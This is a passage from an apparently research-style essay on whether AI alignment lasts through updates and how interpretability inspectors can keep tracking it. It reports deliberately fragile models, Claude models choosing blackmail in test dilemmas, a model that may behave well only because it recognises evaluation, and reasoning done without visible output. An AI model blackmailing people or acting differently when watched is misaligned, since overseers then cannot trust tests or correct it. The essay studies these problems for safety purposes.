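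Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove a much more general result about networks with many spare weights. No amount of testing a model's answers can guarantee that it will still behave well after an update, even if the update uses harmless data. They also built language models that did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of safety, honesty and privacy. After a single update on everyday instructions, these models failed badly, while the ordinary models hardly changed. The failures were much weaker when the update used mathematics problems, which had little in common with the data used to build the models.

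The researchers made these models fragile on purpose, and they do not claim that normal training produces such extreme fragility. The ordinary models in the same experiment are some evidence that it usually does not. But the proof limits what a developer can conclude from a good test result, because the result describes the current version of a model and a lasting value must also persist in later versions.

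### How far alignment training reaches

For a value to cover new situations, training has to change behavior beyond the cases in the training data. Kutasov's team tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in 22% of their test dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it on the same kind of example, but with the assistant also reasoning about its ethics, lowered the rate to about 3%.

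In the most efficient data set, a user rather than the AI faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer based on Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Training on this data matched the best result from test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of checks for misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never chose blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models.

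In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. However, the improvement seems to be tied partly to a particular character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This fits the evidence from the Assistant Axis that good conduct depends on which character a model is playing.

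These experiments measured behavior, so they cannot show what inside the model produces the improvement. Reasons may work better than examples because they strengthen one signal that many circuits use. They may also teach the model to group new dilemmas with familiar ones, as the view based on preserved relations would predict. Researchers could compare these explanations by looking for a direction in the model's activations that affects choices in the advice conversations, then testing whether shifting the activations along it also changes choices in the dilemmas.

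Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems did worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents portrayed good or bad AI systems. In the ship experiment, midtraining raised a model's compliance from 19% to 53% on two rules that later training never demonstrated, a real improvement but still well short of reliable.

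The constitution documents helped at Anthropic, but researchers there do not regard the problem as solved. Lindsey (2026) judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect it only in narrow settings. A disposition that exists only in some settings can be stable there without being the broad value its developers intended.

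### Lasting is different from being easy to check

A value may persist without a fixed carrier, but a changing carrier makes the value harder to check from inside the model. The model's own circuits may remain compatible with a changing carrier because training adjusts both together. An inspector's probe is not part of that training, so it can go out of date even when the value it was meant to detect is unchanged. To keep detecting the value, the inspector needs either a fixed carrier or a way to track its changes.

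Checking a model's internal activity is becoming more important. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly scored 0% for misconduct on Anthropic's existing tests. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only because it is being tested, so Lindsey's team altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware of being evaluated. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor internal activity directly.

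What an inspector should examine depends on what carries the value. If a fixed direction carries it, the inspector may only need to find that direction once and check occasionally that pushing along it still changes the model's choices. If preserved relations between patterns carry it, the inspector has to compare whole sets of patterns, including some whose connection to action is known, because a reflection preserves the relations and would otherwise go unnoticed. If a correcting process maintains the value, the inspector has to examine the training data, the reward signal and any frozen copy the process uses as a reference, as well as the model's activity.

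Realignment can help when the carrier moves, but like the behavioral tests, it can miss values that the chosen prompts don't test. If an inspector fits a map from a new model's activity to an old one's using only prompts where $x_2$ is 0, the map may make an old probe work perfectly on those prompts and still give no information about $b$. The inspector therefore has to include prompts where the values that matter conflict, and check what the model chooses as well as whether it recognizes the conflict.

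Developers could instead try to keep a carrier fixed by penalizing any change in a chosen direction during training. This would make the direction easier to find, but later layers could still change so that it had no effect or the opposite effect. The penalty might also make the model worse at learning new tasks, as happened with image classifiers when researchers held their old activity in place.

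A more flexible method is to save many versions of a model during training and match each one to the next. Bhatia and colleagues saved versions every 100 or 500 steps, which let them see when a stance changed. An inspector could refit the probes to each version and retest whether the activity they detect affects the model's choices. Small changes between versions make it easier to tell whether a carrier has moved or disappeared. If a company keeps only the first and last versions, the inspector has to match them across the whole change.
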